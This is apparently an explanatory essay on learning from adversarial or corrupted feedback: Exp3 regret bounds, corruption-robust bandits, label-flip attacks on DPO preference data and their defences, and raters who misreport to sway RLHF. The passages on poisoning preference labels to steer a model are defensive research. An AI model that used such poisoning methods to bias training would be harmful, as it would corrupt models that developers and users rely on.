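*The Nonstochastic Multiarmed Bandit Problem* (Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, 2002) introduced Exp3, a learner that keeps its regret low whatever rewards the opponent chooses. Each of the K actions has a weight w, which starts at 1. Each trial has four steps.

1. Turn the weights into probabilities: pᵢ = (1 − γ)·wᵢ/(w₁ + … + w_K) + γ/K.
2. Draw an action and receive its reward x, between 0 and 1.
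3. Estimate the chosen action's reward as x/pᵢ, and every other action's reward as zero.
4. Multiply the chosen action's weight by e^(γx/(K·pᵢ)).

Suppose there are two actions and γ = 0.1. The learner starts with a 50% chance of choosing each, chooses action 1 and gets a reward of 1. The estimate is 1/0.5 = 2, action 1's weight rises to e^0.1 = 1.105, and p₁ rises to 52.2%. If p₁ had been at its minimum of 5%, the estimate would have been 20 and the weight would have grown by a factor of 2.7.

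Dividing by the probability is called importance weighting. The learner sees an action's reward only a fraction pᵢ of the time, but counts it 1/pᵢ times as much, so on average the estimate equals the true reward. The term γ/K forces the learner to keep exploring. Auer and colleagues explain that without it, the learner could miss a good action whose first rewards were low.

Reward-inaction has neither feature. Suppose the teacher has c = (0.2, 0.4) and an opponent controls only the first 100 replies, always rewarding action 2 and never rewarding action 1. With a = 0.1, p₁ typically falls to about 0.00003, and the learner ends on the worse action in more than 99% of runs, even though every later reply is honest. Under Exp3, the estimated total for action 2 is on average 100 ahead after the false replies. Honest replies reduce this lead by 0.2 per trial, so the totals are level again after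 about 500 trials.

With the best choice of γ for a known number of trials, Exp3's expected regret is at most

2.63·√(T·K·ln K)

| Number of actions K | Bound for 10,000 trials | Bound for 1,000,000 trials |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 310 (3.1% of trials) | 3,100 (0.3%) |
| 10 | 1,260 (13%) | 12,600 (1.3%) |
| 100 | 5,640 (56%) | 56,400 (5.6%) |

For two actions and a million trials, the best γ is about 0.0009. With this value, Exp3 tries even its least likely action about once in 2,200 trials, and multiplies any reward from that trial by about 2,200.

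Auer and colleagues also proved that no learner can do much better. For any learner, some choice of rewards causes an expected regret of at least √(KT)/20, or T/20 if there are more actions than trials. Later methods removed the remaining factor of √(log K) from the upper bound, according to the survey *Learning in repeated auctions* (2020). Language models have far more possible answers than they will ever have trials. The lower bound therefore implies that if the reward for one answer reveals nothing about the others, no training method can guarantee that the regret per trial goes to zero.

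The bound of 3,100 also applies only to the average over runs, and a single run of Exp3 can do much worse. A variant called Exp3.P adds a bonus for actions that the learner rarely tries. With two actions and a million trials, its regret stays below about 31,000 in at least 99% of runs. *An algorithm with nearly optimal pseudo-regret for both stochastic and adversarial bandits* (2016) notes that this kind of high-probability guarantee also holds when the opponent reacts to the learner's past choices, whereas a bound on average performance may not.

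### When low regret is not enough

A learner can have low regret and still do badly if every fixed action does badly. Suppose there are ten actions and the opponent rewards one action per trial, in rotation. Always choosing the same action earns 100,000 rewards in a million trials, and Exp3 meets its bound if it earns about 87,000. Choosing at random also earns about 100,000, while a learner that noticed the pattern could earn nearly a million.

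Regret also counts the rewards the learner receives, even if they are false. Gupta, Koren and Talwar (2019), in *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*, give an example in which action 1 should always be rewarded, action 2 never should, and the opponent swaps their rewards on a random half of the trials. The rewards then don't show which action is better, so the learner can only guess. In 1,000 trials, it earns on average 250 fewer rewards than action 1 on the unswapped half and 250 more on the swapped half, so its regret is zero even though half of its choices are wrong.

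Gupta and colleagues measure regret by the actions' true rewards, because someone whose system learns from fake reviews gains nothing from pleasing the fake reviewers. No learner can keep this regret low if the opponent can falsify all the feedback, so the guarantees assume a limit on how much the opponent can change.

### An opponent with a limited budget

*Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions* (Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme, 2018) proposed a model in which most feedback is honest. At each trial, a stationary teacher draws a reward for every action, and an opponent may alter these rewards before the learner sees the one for its chosen action. The corruption budget C limits the sum, over all trials, of the largest change to any reward on each trial. If every reward is 0 or 1, C is the number of trials the opponent can spoil. One of the paper's examples is click fraud, in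 which a program repeatedly triggers a competitor's advertisement without clicking on it.

A few well-timed false replies can defeat methods designed for honest teachers. One such method tries all the actions in turn and permanently drops an action once its average reward is clearly below another's. Suppose the true reward rates are 0.8 and 0.6, and the learner plans for a million trials. With a typical margin of error, √(ln T/n) after n tries, the learner would need about 1,400 honest replies for each action before dropping the worse one. If an opponent instead reports no reward for every try of the better action and a full reward for every try of the worse one, the learner drops the better action after about 56 tries of each. It never tries that action again, so these 112 false replies reduce its total reward by about 200,000.

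Lykouris and colleagues run several copies of this method and use some much less often than others. A copy that handles 1% of trials receives on average one of 100 false replies, so it learns slowly but is affected little by them, and its results can override those of the faster copies. Their algorithm does not need C as an input, but its regret is roughly the regret without corruption *multiplied* by KC.

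Gupta and colleagues replaced the multiplication with an addition. Their learner never drops an action. It works in periods of growing length, tries each action less often the worse it looked in the previous period, and ignores everything earlier, so a burst of false replies has a limited effect. If Δᵢ is the gap between action i's reward rate and the best one, the regret is of order

K·C + Σ 1/Δᵢ

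apart from logarithmic factors. With two actions, a gap of 0.2 and 1,000 false replies, the corruption term is 2,000, against roughly 10,000 under the earlier method. These figures leave out large constants. With the constants in the proof, the first period alone would last about 21,000 trials.

Random swaps show why some loss is unavoidable. If the opponent swaps the rewards on a random half of the first 2C trials, it uses about C of its budget and makes those trials useless to the learner. The learner then chooses the worse action C times on average, even if it knows C and the opponent's plan. Later methods come close to this limit. *A Near-optimal, Scalable and Parallelizable Framework for Stochastic Bandits* (2025) lists a 2021 result by Zimmert and Seldin with a corruption term of C instead of K·C. *Efficient and Optimal Policy Gradient Algorithm for Corrupted Multi-armed Bandits* (2025)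 presents a rule that achieves the best possible growth rates with and without corruption. The rule belongs to the same broad family as GRPO, but it is specially designed and the result assumes a fixed set of actions, so the result does not show that GRPO is robust.

### An opponent who sees the action first

The results above assume that the opponent doesn't know which action the learner will draw. A dishonest human rater is a stronger opponent, because raters read an answer before judging it. Di and Gu (2026) explain in *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* that importance weighting fails against an opponent who sees the chosen action. If the learner chooses an action 1% of the time, a false reward of 1 for it counts as 100, and the opponent can save the whole budget for those trials.

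Their learner withstands this opponent if it knows C and if each action's reward is a weighted sum of d known features. For K actions, its regret is of order

√(d·T·log K) + d·C

and no learner can improve on the term d·C by more than logarithmic factors. The features also help with large numbers of actions. With ten features, a million actions and a million trials, the bound is about 12,000 + 10C, ignoring constants and smaller factors. Without features, no learner could guarantee a small loss per trial in this case.

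Not knowing C is a serious problem against this opponent. *A Jointly Efficient and Near-Optimal Algorithm for Heteroskedastic Generalized Linear Bandits* (2026) describes a trade-off from earlier work. If a learner doesn't know C and has regret of at most R when all feedback is honest, corruption of order R/d is enough to make its regret grow in proportion to T. For the learner with R = 12,000 and d = 10, this is on the order of 1,200 false replies in a million. The learner can use an overestimate of C instead, but this increases its regret even if that much corruption never occurs.

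### False comparisons

With preference labels, the opponent has a simpler choice, since it can only flip a label or leave it. *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits from Adversarial Feedback* (Di, He and Gu, 2024) studies a learner that receives a prompt, picks two answers and asks which is better. The opponent sees both answers and the honest label, and can flip up to C labels in total. Honest labels follow the Bradley-Terry model or a similar one, and an answer's score is again a weighted sum of d features.

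The learner gives less weight to labels on pairs it is uncertain about, where a false label could shift its estimates most. Its regret is of order

(d·√T + d·C)/κ

where κ is the smallest slope of the curve that turns score gaps into preference probabilities. Under Bradley-Terry, 1/κ is about 22 if gaps can reach three and about 400 if they can reach six. On such lopsided pairs, honest labels reveal little about the size of the gap, because nearly all of them agree. A second version of the method removes κ from the term in √T but not from the term in C.

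Ignoring κ, the two terms are equal when C = √T. In a million comparisons, flipping 1,000 labels, or 0.1%, can therefore double the bound. If the opponent flips a fixed share of the labels, C grows in proportion to T, and the loss per trial no longer goes to zero. *Versatile Dueling Bandits* (2022) has the same limit for a fixed list of actions, since its regret grows more slowly than T only if C does. Random flips at a known rate below one half do much less harm, since they only increase the amount of data needed.

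Ignoring the possibility of false labels can also make learning worse. *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (2026) proves that a standard method that treats all feedback as ideal can have higher regret than necessary. *Learning from Imperfect Human Feedback* (2024) bounds the regret by the sum of a term for choosing under ordinary uncertainty and a term for the false feedback, so a designer can analyse them separately.

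### False labels in a fixed dataset

Most preference training uses labels that developers have already collected, so the learner can't ask again about a suspicious pair. *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2024) assumes that an opponent has corrupted a fraction ε of the data, including the labels, the descriptions of the answers or both. If the data cover every kind of behaviour well, the loss in quality from corruption is nearly proportional to ε. Under a weaker condition on coverage, the loss is only guaranteed to be of order ε^(1/4). Ignoring constants, the guaranteed limit on the loss from 1% corruption is about 0.01 in the first case and 0.32 in the second. More data of the same kind does not remove this loss.

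*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, October 2026) presents a defence for DPO. The attacker can flip any K of the N labels, for example to pull the model toward a particular set of answers. The developer knows an upper limit on K but not which labels are false, and has no trusted labels to check against.

The defence relies on the fact that flipping a label in DPO changes the gradient by a fixed amount when the log-probability of an answer depends linearly on its features, apart from a constant for each prompt. Let v be the difference between the features of the two answers. If the model gives the labelled preference an 80% chance, the pair contributes −0.2βv to the gradient. Flipping the label changes this to +0.8βv. The difference is βv whatever the model currently predicts, so the developer can calculate before training starts how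 much damage each flip could do. The size of the difference is also the same whether or not someone has already flipped the label.

The main method removes the K pairs with the largest possible damage, without trying to guess which labels are false. A softer version keeps these pairs but gives them less weight. The theorem limits how far the gradient can be from that of ordinary DPO on clean data, for every choice of K flips. The limit has one part for the honest information lost with the removed pairs and another for the flips that remain:

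[K·s + (sum of the K largest scores)]/N + K·s/(N − K)

A pair's score is the length of βv, and s is the largest score among the remaining pairs. If training stays within a bounded region where the loss has enough curvature, the final model stays within a fixed distance of the clean one, no matter how long training lasts.

No score can exceed 2β. If every pair scored 2β, the limit would be 0.06β with 1% of labels flipped and 2.06β with 30% flipped. The limit at 30% is slightly larger than the largest gradient any pair can have, so the theorem's guarantee is very weak there.

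Yang and colleagues ran their main experiment on 160,000 comparisons from Stanford Human Preferences, a dataset built from Reddit posts, and flipped 30% of the labels. They used KL divergence, which is zero for identical distributions, to measure how far each trained model's answer probabilities were from those of a model trained on clean labels. When the attack flipped the pairs with the largest scores, the divergence was 0.155 for ordinary DPO, 0.064 for the softer method and 0.018 for full removal. But this attack is the ideal case for removal, because the defence discards exactly the pairs that the attacker flipped. The remaining 0.018 comes from training on less data.

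A more realistic attack flipped labels selected to push the model toward a target. Removal reduced the distance by only 9%, from 0.130 to 0.118, in a comparison where all the methods included an extra penalty for moving away from the reference model. Yang and colleagues also tested the methods on Anthropic's dataset and on UltraFeedback, a set of comparisons labelled by a language model. Across the three datasets, the methods with the extra penalty beat ordinary DPO when 20% to 30% of labels were false, but at lower rates the defence could do more harm than the attack.

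Apart from preliminary tests with small neural networks, these experiments trained a simple model with 384 adjustable numbers on top of a fixed text encoder. They measured how close the trained model was to the clean model, not how good its answers were. The guarantee fails if the developer underestimates K, and overestimating it throws away honest labels.

### Raters who misreport to get their way

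Raters may also misreport to bring the model closer to their own views, without wanting to harm it. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) calls a training method strategyproof if no rater can do better by misreporting, whatever the others do. It uses an example like the following to show that existing methods fail this test. One rater cares only about humour and the other only about detail. Answer A scores 0.5 on both, and answer B scores 0.75 on humour and 0 on detail.

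| | First rater, honest | First rater, misreporting | Second rater, honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Answer B | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |

If both raters are honest, a method that maximises average satisfaction chooses A, which gives an average of 0.5. If the first rater pretends to dislike detail as much as they like humour, the method chooses B. The first rater gains 0.25 and the second loses 0.5. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that in the worst case, a single rater can destroy almost all the satisfaction the group could have had.

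The ordinary pooled reward model can also be manipulated because it ranks answers by Borda count. In the earlier example with five raters, it ranked B first with 70% and A second with 60%, although three raters preferred A. If two of these three falsely claim that C is better than B, B's count falls to 50% and A wins. In this example the lie raises average satisfaction from 1.4 to 1.8, so manipulation doesn't always hurt the group.

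Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that any strategyproof method, meaning one where no rater can gain by misreporting their preferences, achieves in the worst case at most 1/k of the best possible average satisfaction among k raters. That is 20% with five raters and 1% with 100. The proof uses a classic voting theorem that a strategyproof method must either always follow one fixed rater or only ever choose between two fixed answers. Following one rater fails when everyone else disagrees with that rater, and choosing between two answers fails when nobody likes either. More data does not raise the limit, which holds even if the method learns every reported preference exactly.

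They therefore propose a method that is only approximately strategyproof. It estimates from each rater's labels how much that rater values each feature, takes the median across raters, and chooses cautiously where the estimates are uncertain. Suppose three raters value humour at 1, 2 and 9. The median is 2, and it stays at 2 if the third rater claims 90, but the average would rise from 4 to 31. The third rater can move the median only by claiming less than 2, which moves it further from 9.

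The guarantee requires that the model can adjust each feature independently of the others. This fails in the example of humour and detail if A and B are the only possible answers, because more humour then means less detail. If the condition holds and each rater labels n pairs that cover the possible behaviours well, misreporting gains a rater at most an amount of order √(d/n). The loss in average satisfaction is at most of order

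√(d/k) + k·√(d/n)

With ten features, 100 raters and 1,000 labels each, the possible gain from lying is about 0.1, ignoring constants. But the second term of the loss is about 10, which is too large to guarantee anything. Reducing that term to 0.1 would take ten million labels from each rater. Adding raters reduces the first term but increases the second.

The first term also relies on the median approaching the average as the number of raters grows, which need not happen when opinions are lopsided. In the Pell Grant example, the information raises average satisfaction, but the median user is worse off for reading it, so a method based on the median would leave it out. The median resists exaggeration because it does not depend on how strongly people feel, so it also gives no extra weight to the minority who honestly have the most to gain.
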